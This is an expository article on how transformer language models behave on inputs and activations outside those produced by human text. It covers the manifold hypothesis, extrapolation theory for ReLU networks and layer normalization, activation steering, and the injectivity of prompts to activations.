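# Language models away from their data: what lies outside the inputs and activations that human text produces

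## Inputs, embeddings, activations and the idea of a data manifold

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. Most current ones are transformers, neural networks that convert text into lists of numbers and compute with those. Developers train language models on human writing, but the models can run on any input in the right format, including strings nobody would type. With a little extra code, they can also run on lists of numbers that correspond to no text. Several lines of research study how models behave in these cases, often calling it behaviour "off the data manifold", but they do not always use the phrase for the same cases.

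### A short text on its way through a transformer

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "Data visualization empowers" to introduce GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary: "Data", " visualization", " em" and "powers". GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, according to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). It is built up from the 256 possible bytes, so the model can assign a probability to any Unicode string. The software then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, which turns the input into a list of four whole numbers.

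Each number picks out one column of a learned table. That column is the token embedding, and in the smallest GPT-2 it holds 768 numbers. The model adds another learned vector that depends on the token's position. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, who wrote the whole architecture out as pseudocode, give the sum for the t-th token of a text x as

e = W_e[:, x[t]] + W_p[:, t],

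where W_e is the table of token embeddings and W_p the table of positions.

From here on, each of the four positions carries a running vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks, and each block adds to the stream twice. Its attention step scores how well the current position matches itself and each earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted average of information from those positions. Its feed-forward step (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) then works on each position separately. An activation is any vector the model computes at one layer and one position.

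Before either step reads the stream, layer normalization rescales the vector. It subtracts the mean m of the 768 components, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale γ and offset β to each component:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m) / √(v + ε) + β,

where v is the variance, ε is a tiny positive constant and ⊙ means component-by-component multiplication. Leave out γ and β, and the result has length √768, about 27.7, almost regardless of how long x was. Doubling a residual-stream vector therefore hardly changes what the next step reads. Length still matters in another way, because the step adds its output to the vector as it stood before normalization, and the same addition turns a long vector less than a short one.

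After the last block, the model normalizes once more, multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get 50,257 scores, and converts the scores into positive probabilities for the token after "powers".

### Why there is an output everywhere

None of these steps depends on where its input came from. *Named Tensor Notation* (2021) defines layer normalization and the feed-forward layer as maps from the whole vector space to itself, and self-attention as a map from any sequence of such vectors to another. Layer normalization in Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode has no ε, so it divides by zero when all components of a vector are equal. The version in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) includes ε, which prevents this. With ε, every vector of the right size has an output, except when numbers are too large for the computer to store.

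Training covers far fewer inputs. In Phuong and Hutter's account, the training texts are samples from a distribution over token sequences, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the log loss, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the actual next token. The loss has one term for each prediction on the training texts, so it has none for a sequence that never occurs there or for an input vector outside the embedding table.

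Training also determines a model's outputs on inputs outside its data, because the same parameters produce every output. Fitting a news article, for example, also determines the output on a random vector, though nobody chose or corrected that output. Other inputs are rare in the training data rather than absent. Radford and colleagues mention that the string "<UNK>", common in some test sets, occurs 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of GPT-2's training text, so the model has had some training on it, but very little.

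### Three kinds of unoccupied region

**Unnatural token sequences** are lists of real tokens in an order that people would not write. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows 50,257¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, sequences of ten tokens. We can roughly estimate how many of these look like text from perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If the perplexity is 20, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, typical ten-token sequences, which is about one in 10³⁴ of the total.

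This calculation is only an illustration. The assumed perplexity of 20 is in the right range, since Radford and colleagues report 17.48 and 18.34 for their largest model on two collections of Wikipedia text, although those figures are not per token. "Typical" also leaves out rare sentences that are good English. The conclusion would still hold if the assumed perplexity were much too low, since a perplexity of 100 would give 10²⁰ typical sequences, which is one in 10²⁷.

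GPT-2's training set was about 40 GB, and a token takes up at least one byte, so the set contains at most 4 × 10¹⁰ stretches of ten tokens. That is under half a percent of 10¹³. Most ordinary text is therefore also new to the model, so a sequence's absence from the training data doesn't make it unnatural.

**Non-token embeddings** are input vectors that belong to no token. The embedding table gives 50,257 points in a continuous space of 768 dimensions, and the rest of that space corresponds to no token. The midpoint between the embeddings of "cat" and "dog", for example, is almost certainly a non-token embedding. Typing text can never produce it, but a researcher can bypass the table and feed the vector in directly. Researchers can also use optimization to search the space for inputs that produce a desired output, called soft prompts. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) write in *Token Embeddings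 Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* that the transformer is usually assumed to act on the entire space, but in practice it acts only on the part where the tokens are.

**Activations that ordinary text does not produce** can occur at any layer after the embedding. A natural activation is one that arises when the model reads ordinary text and nobody interferes. Researchers produce activations outside this set when they overwrite an activation with values from another run (activation patching) or add a chosen vector to it (activation steering). Gibberish prompts may also produce them. An activation is prompt-reachable if some token sequence, sensible or not, produces it exactly. The prompt-reachable activations therefore include the natural ones and many more. One can try to prove from the architecture whether a given vector is prompt-reachable.

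It is useful to distinguish these regions because a result about one may not hold for another. A gibberish prompt uses only embeddings that occurred in training. A non-token embedding might produce an ordinary-looking activation after a few layers, and a patched activation can be unusual even when every token in the prompt is normal.

### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a set that looks like flat space when you zoom in far enough on any of its points. The surface of the Earth, for example, sits in three-dimensional space, but two coordinates are enough to specify a location on it. Its intrinsic dimension is therefore two, while its ambient dimension is three. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real data with many coordinates lie close to a manifold of much lower dimension.

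The idea developed in work on images and speech. A photograph of an object has as many coordinates as pixels, but if only the lighting and camera angle change, the possible photographs vary in just a few ways. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013) reviewed two decades of methods that assumed the hypothesis. They cite a study which found that image patches of 3 × 3 pixels, which are points in nine dimensions, lie roughly on a Klein bottle, a two-dimensional closed surface with no inside or outside. They aimed to develop an algorithm to test from random samples whether the hypothesis holds.

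To do that, they had to restrict which manifolds count. Otherwise any finite data set would satisfy the hypothesis, since a curve with enough bends can pass through all its points. They fix a dimension d, a maximum volume V and a minimum reach τ. Reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. For a circle it equals the radius, because the centre is equally close to every point on the circle. A manifold with sharp bends, or with two sheets that almost touch, has a small reach. The algorithm then reports either that some manifold within roughly these limits has a mean squared distance of about ε from the data, or that none does. Both answers hold only up to a constant factor, and in borderline cases both can be correct.

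The number of samples the test needs does not depend on the ambient dimension, but it depends heavily on the manifold's dimension d, through a term V/τᵈ. At a reach τ of 0.1, this term multiplies V by 100 for a surface and by 10²⁰ for a 20-dimensional manifold. Robinson and colleagues also object that the paper leaves out the values of key constants, so nobody can run the test as it stands. The paper is still useful here because it shows what a precise version of the hypothesis has to specify.

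*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) makes the usual argument for language, which is that grammar and meaning restrict what people write, so text has fewer degrees of freedom than its format allows, and learned representations inherit this. The count of ten-token sequences supports the premise but doesn't establish that there is a manifold. A tiny fraction of a space can be a smooth surface, but it can also be a set of scattered points, a branching tree, or a few sheets of different dimension that meet.

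Some researchers have therefore weakened the claim. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) follows earlier work by Lerman and collaborators in proposing a set of manifolds rather than one. *Manifold Bandits* (2026), which groups prompts by their internal representations, requires only enough local regularity for neighbourhoods to be meaningful. It cites work that describes the representations as stratified, meaning built from pieces that may differ in dimension.

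Papers also differ on which points the manifold hypothesis covers. Robinson and colleagues complain that many AI papers assume the hypothesis without saying so, and their statistical test rejects it for the token embeddings of four models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that finding and claims a manifold only for the activations from the first layer on, citing low estimates of intrinsic dimension. Those estimates are weaker support than they may seem, because an estimator returns a number for any set of points, whether or not they lie on a manifold.

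The word "manifold" can also refer to something much smaller. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), one manifold consists of the activations for 99 prompts of the form "They are {age} years old", at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. These points fall along a line, which shows something about how the model represents age but little about the region that all text fills.

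### Boundaries, holes and the choice of scale

Geometry concerns distances, angles and curvature, while topology concerns the properties that stay the same when one bends or stretches a set without tearing or gluing it, such as the number of separate pieces and holes. A circle and a long thin ellipse have different geometry but the same topology. Both surround a gap, called a hole. A hollow sphere surrounds a cavity, which is a hole of one dimension higher.

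*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that, at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the values of a cyclic concept form a near-circular loop in the two directions of greatest variation. The average of two vectors from opposite sides of such a loop would lie near its middle, between natural points but away from all of them.

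"Boundary" has two meanings here. In mathematics, the boundary of a manifold is its edge, such as the rim of a disc. In discussions of language models, it more often means the place where the natural region stops and the empty space around it begins. A sphere has no edge, but a point just above its surface is still off the sphere. Similarly, if natural activations lie near a thin manifold, one can leave the natural region from any point by moving perpendicular to the manifold, without reaching an edge.

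Researchers can only measure finitely many points, and a finite set of points has dimension zero and no loops. It acquires a more interesting shape only when someone chooses a scale at which to blur it. For example, seven points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 can each be blurred into a disc of radius r. The discs stay separate until r reaches about 0.43, when they join into a ring with a hole in the middle. At r = 1 they cover the centre and the hole disappears. Persistent homology does this for all scales and records when each piece or hole appears and disappears. A hole that lasts from 0.43 to 1, as this one does, is decent evidence of a loop, while one that disappears by 0.45 may be an accident of sampling.

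"Off-manifold" also depends on scale. A new activation will almost never exactly match one in the sample, so the term is meaningful only with a distance or density measure and a threshold.

### Lengths and angles in high dimensions

Intuition from three dimensions can mislead in spaces with this many dimensions. For example, random vectors nearly all have about the same length. If each of a vector's d components is drawn independently from a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), its squared length is a sum of d terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The squared length is therefore about d, with a standard deviation of √(2d), and the length is about √d, with a standard deviation of about 1/√2. In 4,096 dimensions, the length is about 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The probability density is highest at the origin, but almost no samples fall near it because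 there is far more volume farther out.

Averaging two typical, independent draws therefore produces an atypical vector. Its length is about 64/√2, or 45, which is more than 25 standard deviations below the usual length.

Random directions are nearly perpendicular to each other. The cosine of the angle between two of them averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, here 1/64, so the angle averages 90 degrees with a standard deviation of about 0.9 degrees. A random push therefore hardly moves an activation along any direction fixed in advance. Suppose that natural activations varied only within a flat 64-dimensional subspace of the 4,096 dimensions. On average, only 1/64 of a random push's squared length would lie inside the subspace, so nearly all of the push would point away from the data.

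Unlike the components of a standard Gaussian vector, those of real activations have unequal variances and are correlated. This lowers the effective number of dimensions and weakens both effects, so the figures here are a baseline to compare measurements with. Layer normalization also sets every vector's length to √d before applying its learned scale and offset, so a vector with an abnormal length but an ordinary direction may give the next layer a normal input.

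## What theory predicts for a network far from its training data

A network's architecture and training method restrict its output far from the training data, even though the data do not determine it there. Theorems describe these restrictions for simple networks. Most of them cover networks that take a single vector of fixed size and have no attention, so applying them to a transformer requires a separate argument.

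### Polytopes and linear regions

The easiest networks to analyse consist of ReLU units (rectified linear units). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. The inputs that share an on-off pattern form a polytope, a region with flat faces that may extend to infinity. Within one polytope, the whole network computes a single affine function f(z) = Vz + a, where z is the input, V is a matrix and a is a constant vector (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*). The matrix and the vector change at each face, but the output doesn't jump there.

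Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 1), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 2), s = h₁ − 2h₂.

The lines x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 cut the plane into four polytopes:

| h₁ | h₂ | Output s |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| on | off | x₁ − 1 |
| off | on | 4 − 2x₂ |
| on | on | x₁ − 2x₂ + 3 |

Along the ray of points (t, t) outwards from the origin, the output is zero until t = 1, rises to 1 at t = 2, and from there equals 3 − t, so it keeps falling as t grows. Data that stopped at t = 2 would include none of this fall.

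Every ray from the origin eventually stays within a single polytope, however many units the network has. This is because polytopes are convex, so a ray cannot re-enter one it has left, and there are only finitely many of them.

Hein and colleagues used this to show that a ReLU classifier gives near-certain predictions far from its data. If s in the example is the score for class A, and class B has a fixed score of zero, the softmax function gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). At t = 3 this is 50 per cent. At t = 13 the score is −10, and the network assigns class B a probability of 99.995 per cent, though only the distance has changed. In general, the gap between two class scores grows in proportion to distance along the last stretch, so the softmax probability of the higher-scoring class tends to 1.

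The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided no two rows of V are identical in any region. The example breaks this condition in the region where both units are off, and the probabilities stay at 50 per cent along (−t, −t) however large t gets. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak for normally trained networks. They contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all the bumps, every score is near zero, so every class gets about the same probability. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds a class to a ReLU classifier and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the training data.

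All of these predictions require inputs that can grow without bound. Hein and colleagues point out that pixel values have a fixed range. In a language model, only embeddings that don't correspond to any token can move indefinitely far along a ray.

### How soon the straight line begins

The last face on a ray might be very far away, so knowing that the output is eventually straight tells us little about inputs just outside the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied how soon the straight part begins. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with two layers in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, an idealization in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights and learns in infinitely small steps. The prediction of such a network, averaged over the random starting weights, is a weighted sum over the training inputs xᵢ:

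f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ).

The kernel Θ(x, xᵢ) is the dot product of the gradients of the output with respect to the weights at x and at xᵢ. It measures how much a small training step on xᵢ moves the prediction at x. In a ReLU network, the kernel grows roughly in proportion to the length of x, and the prediction generally grows with it.

Xu and colleagues prove that the slope along a ray comes within ε of a constant once the distance is of order 1/ε. In their experiments with ordinary finite networks, the predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside the training range, where a linear fit always had an R² above 0.99. Networks trained on quadratic, cosine or square-root functions therefore extrapolated badly. Networks trained on a linear function extrapolated well if the training data covered all directions from the origin, and much worse if one coordinate of the data was constant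 or had only one sign.

Extrapolation also depends on the activation function. Networks with tanh units extrapolated a tanh function well, but not other functions. Many transformers use smooth functions such as GELU instead of ReLU. This rules out exact polytopes but has less effect far from the training data, because GELU is close to ReLU for large inputs.

### A drift towards a constant guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks mostly on images and tested them on increasingly unusual ones, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. As the inputs became easier to tell apart from the training data, the outputs moved towards the "optimal constant solution", the best single guess for a network that ignores its input. For a classifier, this guess is the frequency of each label in training. With ten equally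 common digits, it gives each digit a probability of 10 per cent, which looks like the opposite of growing confidence.

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to shrinking activations. The weight matrices of a trained network respond mainly to a few directions, and the activations of training inputs lie largely along these. Activations from unusual inputs lie less along them, so multiplying by the weights yields a shorter vector, and the loss accumulates over later layers. The remaining signal comes from the network's learned constants. In the digit and photograph classifiers they examined, these constants alone produced roughly the optimal constant solution. Their theorem supports the shrinking of the signal in a simplified case. In sufficiently deep and wide ReLU networks, training leads to weight matrices of almost rank one, so each responds mainly to a single direction. If an activation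 has no component along that direction at even one layer, almost no signal reaches the output.

The two sets of results cover different ways of moving away from the data. Hein and Xu fix the input's direction and let its length go to infinity. Kang and colleagues change an image's content while its pixel values stay limited, so mainly the direction changes, and their theorem assumes inputs of length at most 1. The two-unit network shows both effects. Its output falls without limit along (t, t) as t grows, but at (−5, −5) both units are off and only the constant is left. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) suggests a further link between the results. With very many input dimensions, the kernel of a ReLU network is nearly constant until inputs become quite long, and most of the volume outside the data may lie within that range.

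Kang and colleagues also list exceptions to the drift. Adversarial images, which an attacker optimizes to fool the network, produced longer activation vectors than normal images did, and outputs farther from the constant guess. In a network that estimates age from faces, speckled noise raised the estimates, possibly because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unusual input can still activate the learned directions, especially if someone has searched for one that does.

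The evidence for text is thin. It comes from one set of Amazon reviews and one small transformer classifier, DistilBERT. The shifted test set contained only reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the average output towards the constant guess. For a model that predicts the next token, the constant guess would be the overall frequency of each token, but Kang and colleagues did not test such a model.

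### Why the convex hull is a poor test

A common definition treats a new point as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training points, and as extrapolation otherwise. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of those points. A new point is outside the hull exactly when it lies farther out in some direction than every training point. High-dimensional spaces have so many directions that this is nearly always true of at least one.

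*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball. As the dimension d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if it is below. The threshold is about 10¹³ points in 100 dimensions and about 5 × 10¹¹² in the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. Real activations do not fill a ball evenly, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but no training set comes close to the second one.

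A low intrinsic dimension does not reduce the number of samples needed for new points to fall inside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues sampled points from a single curve that winds through many dimensions, and the number needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. That number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, which for a winding curve can be the whole space. They also tested image embeddings from a pretrained network, using a million training images from ImageNet. In 10 randomly chosen dimensions out of 512, 90 per cent of the test images were inside the hull, but this fell to 26 per cent in 20 dimensions and 1 per cent in 30.

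Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull can't be what makes networks fail, because networks do well on test images outside it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that, under the hull definition, data of high intrinsic dimension require extrapolation even when the test points come from the training distribution. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls computing the hull "ultimately useless" when there are more dimensions than samples.

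One way to make the convex hull test less strict is to measure how far outside the hull a point lies. *Over-parameterization* (2022) confirms that test images fall outside the hull but adds that the extent of extrapolation is limited. Another way is to enlarge the hull, which *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses. However, the hull can already include regions with no data. A convex set has no holes, so if the activations form a loop, their hull includes the empty middle. Enlarging the hull makes this problem worse.

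Other definitions of "inside" use the network or the distance to the data. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), an input is outside if its gradient points in directions that the training inputs' gradients did not cover. This definition also uses the kernel Θ. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines "extrapolation uncertainty" as the worst performance, on token sequences within a distance δ of the training distribution's support, of any model that fits the training distribution perfectly. This uncertainty cannot decrease as δ grows. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a study of program-writing networks, is consistent with this. The networks occasionally solved tasks beyond the training range if the training set contained a very similar task, and failed farther out.

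### What changes in a transformer

Transformers are not piecewise linear, because attention multiplies value vectors by weights that depend on the input, and layer normalization divides by a quantity that does too. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows that a matrix can still reproduce a model's prediction for a given token sequence almost exactly, in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but the matrix is specific to that sequence. The proof about rays therefore doesn't apply to transformers, because it needs a finite set of linear maps to guarantee that a single one holds from some point on along the ray.

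*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) restores the polytopes by replacing the smooth functions with ReLU approximations. These approximations only have to be accurate near real text, so the resulting polytopes can't be used to predict what happens far from it. Polytopes may also be too small to be the natural regions, since stable regions seem to be larger, though the evidence for this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) is only indirect.

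Layer normalization permits a more direct argument. Let Px be the vector x minus its mean or, as *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes it, the projection of x onto a hyperplane. The formula for layer normalization then becomes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ √d · Px / √(‖Px‖² + dε) + β.

The length of x cancels except for the tiny term dε. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) notes that, with this term, the rescaled vector is never longer than √d.

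Now add a vector αu to a natural activation h, where u has length 1 and α is the strength. As α grows,

LN(h + αu) → γ ⊙ √d · Pu / ‖Pu‖ + β.

The right-hand side does not depend on the natural activation h. Suppose Ph has length 100 and is perpendicular to u, and u has mean zero. At α = 100, the next layer's input, before the scale and offset are applied, points 45 degrees away from u. The angle falls to 5.7 degrees at α = 1,000 and 0.57 degrees at α = 10,000.

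The direction of the added vector u matters as well as how far it moves the activation. If all components of u are equal, then Pu = 0 and layer normalization removes u. Adding a million to every component of an activation would therefore leave the model's output unchanged, apart from rounding errors.

### Why later layers cannot repair a very large vector

The later layers add their own outputs to the residual stream, and one might expect them to correct the disturbance. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, write the stream after L blocks as its starting value plus everything the blocks add. If the intervention comes before the first of these blocks, the result at that position is

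x_L = h + αu + Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_L,

where Φ_ℓ is the combined output of attention and MLP in block ℓ. In a model that normalizes before each step, as GPT-2 does, these steps read only vectors of limited length. Attention then takes a weighted average of bounded value vectors, and the MLP is a continuous function on a bounded set, so each Φ_ℓ has a maximum length that depends only on the weights. The term αu has no maximum. For large enough α it outweighs all the others together, and every later layer reads nearly the same direction.

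The final normalization does the same, so the scores for the next token approach

W_U (γ_f ⊙ √d · Pu / ‖Pu‖ + β_f),

where W_U is the matrix that turns the last vector into scores, and γ_f and β_f belong to the final normalization. This limit contains neither the prompt nor anything computed by the intermediate layers. A similar thing happens if one multiplies a natural activation by a huge number instead of adding to it. The next layer reads almost the same vector as before, but its contribution no longer counts, and the output at that position is as if the model had skipped all remaining layers.

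How large α has to be depends on both the length of h and what the later layers add to the residual stream. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) studied small transformers on a task where the scale of the input should not matter. Blocks of layer normalization and attention easily learned to ignore scale when they had no residual stream. With a residual stream, the trained model compensated by producing attention outputs longer than the vectors already in the stream. A model like this could partly overwrite an added vector of moderate size.

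The argument applies to the position where someone adds the vector. The vector affects later positions only through attention, which takes the normalized version as input, so its contribution to them has limited length. When an experiment asks a model to define an embedding far from every token, only the embedding's direction can affect the answer past a certain length.

### Bounded outputs, and what they leave open

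Layer normalization therefore changes the prediction of Hein and colleagues. Naim and colleagues prove that if a continuous readout follows the final normalization, the output stays within fixed limits for all inputs. The gaps between token scores are then also bounded, and no token's probability tends to 1 merely because a vector grows longer. The limits can still be wide enough to allow near-certainty.

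Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed activation steering in a simplified model without normalization in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. The model's scores are a matrix times h + αv, where v is a steering vector for some concept. They prove that as α increases, most tokens first gain probability and then lose it, and that tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones. At very large α, all probability collapses onto the few tokens whose scores v raises most, as happens with a ReLU classifier in its last linear region. With a final normalization, the probabilities instead approach fixed, nonzero values.

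Ziomek and colleagues show that a single layer normalization anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network keeps the kernel Θ bounded, which bounds the trained network's average prediction. They also show that without layer normalization, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. An appendix extends the bound to many other architectures that begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalization. The bound depends on training, because some weights with the lowest possible training loss give arbitrarily large outputs despite layer normalization.

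Ziomek and colleagues checked the theory on small finite networks. Networks without normalization continued the local trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of networks with normalization soon levelled off. When networks were trained on small proteins and tested on larger ones, those with layer normalization reached an R² of 0.50, against 0.31 for those without. Levelling off helped in this case, but they caution that it would be wrong for data in which the trend continues.

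Naim and colleagues trained transformers to infer a polynomial from examples in the prompt, with coefficients between −1 and 1. For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 within that range. It rose to 0.04 when the range of coefficients doubled and to 27 when it was ten times as wide, though ordinary least squares solves all these problems exactly. The predictions levelled off at fixed values whatever the true answer was. Models trained without the final normalization didn't have this limit, but their errors still rose sharply. Naim and colleagues attribute part of the failure to attention, which can concentrate on a few of the examples under these shifts. These were small models trained on numbers, so the result illustrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how any language model behaves.

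An input can also be far from the training data because it is too long, even if every vector in it is ordinary. If queries and keys have limited length, the attention scores that enter the softmax lie between −λ and λ for some λ. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) considers K nearby tokens that matter and M distant ones that do not. The distant tokens together receive at least

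1 / (1 + (K/M) e^(2λ))

of the attention, which tends to 1 as M grows. With λ = 5 and ten relevant tokens, about 220,000 distant ones are certain to take at least half. The paper presents this as a property of bounded scores and not as a theorem about all trained transformers, since the gap between relevant and irrelevant scores may itself change with length.

Other recent theory covers harder problems. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) studies transformers that apply the same block repeatedly to solve problems about paths in graphs. Under regularity assumptions, a model trained with slightly more repetitions than its hardest examples need can solve problems with much longer paths. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) proves that a standard transformer with suitable weights can compute a rule that interpolation between its examples would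 miss. The paper does not claim that training always produces such weights. Neither theorem covers vectors inserted into the network from outside.

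## Which internal states a prompt can produce

A researcher can write any vector into the residual stream, while a user can change it only through the prompt. Comparing what the two can do requires knowing which activations are prompt-reachable, meaning that some token sequence produces them exactly. At a given layer, the model maps each prompt to the activation at the prompt's last token. This map is injective if different prompts always give different activations, and surjective if every vector of the right dimension comes from some prompt.

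A model can receive only finitely many prompts, because it has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts.

### Why different prompts give different activations

Several steps inside a transformer discard information. For example, layer normalization removes the mean, and attention can average two different sets of vectors to the same value. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore describes transformers as non-invertible on arbitrary inputs but invertible once the inputs are suitably restricted.

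Token sequences are such a restriction. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, consider GPT-style transformers with a smooth activation function such as GELU. The initial parameters come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training consists of T steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. They prove that, with probability one,

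s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

for all prompts s and s′ up to the maximum length. Here r is the final activation at the last token, and θ_T stands for the parameters after training.

The proof uses real-analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. A transformer's activations are real-analytic functions of its parameters because every step in the computation is real-analytic. If such a function is not zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of measure zero, and parameters drawn at random from a density fall in that set with probability zero.

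For example, suppose a toy model with one parameter w maps prompt A to w and prompt B to w². The two outputs are equal only when w is 0 or 1, and a w drawn from a bell curve has probability zero of being exactly either number. The argument fails for the ReLU function, which isn't real-analytic. A model that maps A to max(0, w) and B to max(0, 2w) maps both prompts to 0 for every negative w, which is half of all draws.

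For two real prompts, the relevant function is

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

To show that h is not zero everywhere, we need only one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, we can switch off all the blocks, so that the last activation is just a token embedding plus a position vector. If they differ only at an earlier position, we can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch. The set of parameters that make this pair collide therefore has measure zero. Since there are finitely many pairs, the set of parameters that make at least one pair collide also has measure zero.

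Training preserves this. A gradient step is locally invertible outside a set of measure zero, so it can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but can't flatten one with volume into a set with none. The parameters therefore still have a distribution with a density after each step.

One can build exceptions by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The more important limitation is that the theorem describes an idealized training run. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer but notes that it does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, which are both common. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect injectivity in real models, but it still has to be tested.

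Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, about 5 billion pairs. They counted a pair as a collision if its activations were less than 0.000001 apart, and found none in any model or layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest activations and appended every token in the vocabulary to each, which gave over 343 billion pairs in Google's Gemma 3 1B, and again found no collisions.

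Von Strauss found that activation vectors get longer in later layers, which partly explains why these distances grow with depth. When he divided the distances by the average vector length, those between close pairs stayed roughly stable across layers.

### Recovering the prompt

If no two prompts share an activation, the activation determines the prompt. Trying every possible prompt to find the right one would be infeasible, since even 20 GPT-2 tokens allow about 10⁹⁴ sequences. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid this search with an algorithm called SipIt, which uses the activations at every position of one layer.

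The activation at position t depends only on the tokens up to t, so SipIt can recover a hidden prompt from its activations one token at a time. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "a b". SipIt runs the model on each of the three tokens alone and finds that only a produces the activation recorded at position 1. It then runs "a a", "a b" and "a c", and finds that only "a b" produces the activation recorded at position 2. For T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, this takes at most T|V| trials, or about a million for a 20-token GPT-2 prompt.

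The recorded activations may contain some noise. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the activations that any two candidate tokens would produce after the same prefix. If the noise shifts the activation at that position by less than Δ/2, the correct token's activation is still the closest to the recorded one.

In a test on the smallest GPT-2, SipIt recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, including ten that were random token sequences. It took 28 seconds on average when it used gradients to choose which tokens to try first, and over an hour when it tried tokens in random order.

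SipIt uses the activations at all positions to recover a prompt. Under the theorem, the last activation alone determines the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work.

### What rounding changes

The theorem is about real numbers, but computers store rounded ones. With 16 bits per component, the 768 components of a GPT-2 activation can take at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ combinations, or about 10³⁶⁹⁹. There are far more possible prompts, 10⁴⁸¹⁴, so some must share a last-token activation. With 32 bits there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ combinations, enough for every prompt to have a different one. In Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, some prompts must share an activation once prompts reach around 3,900 tokens, well below the model's limit of about 128,000.

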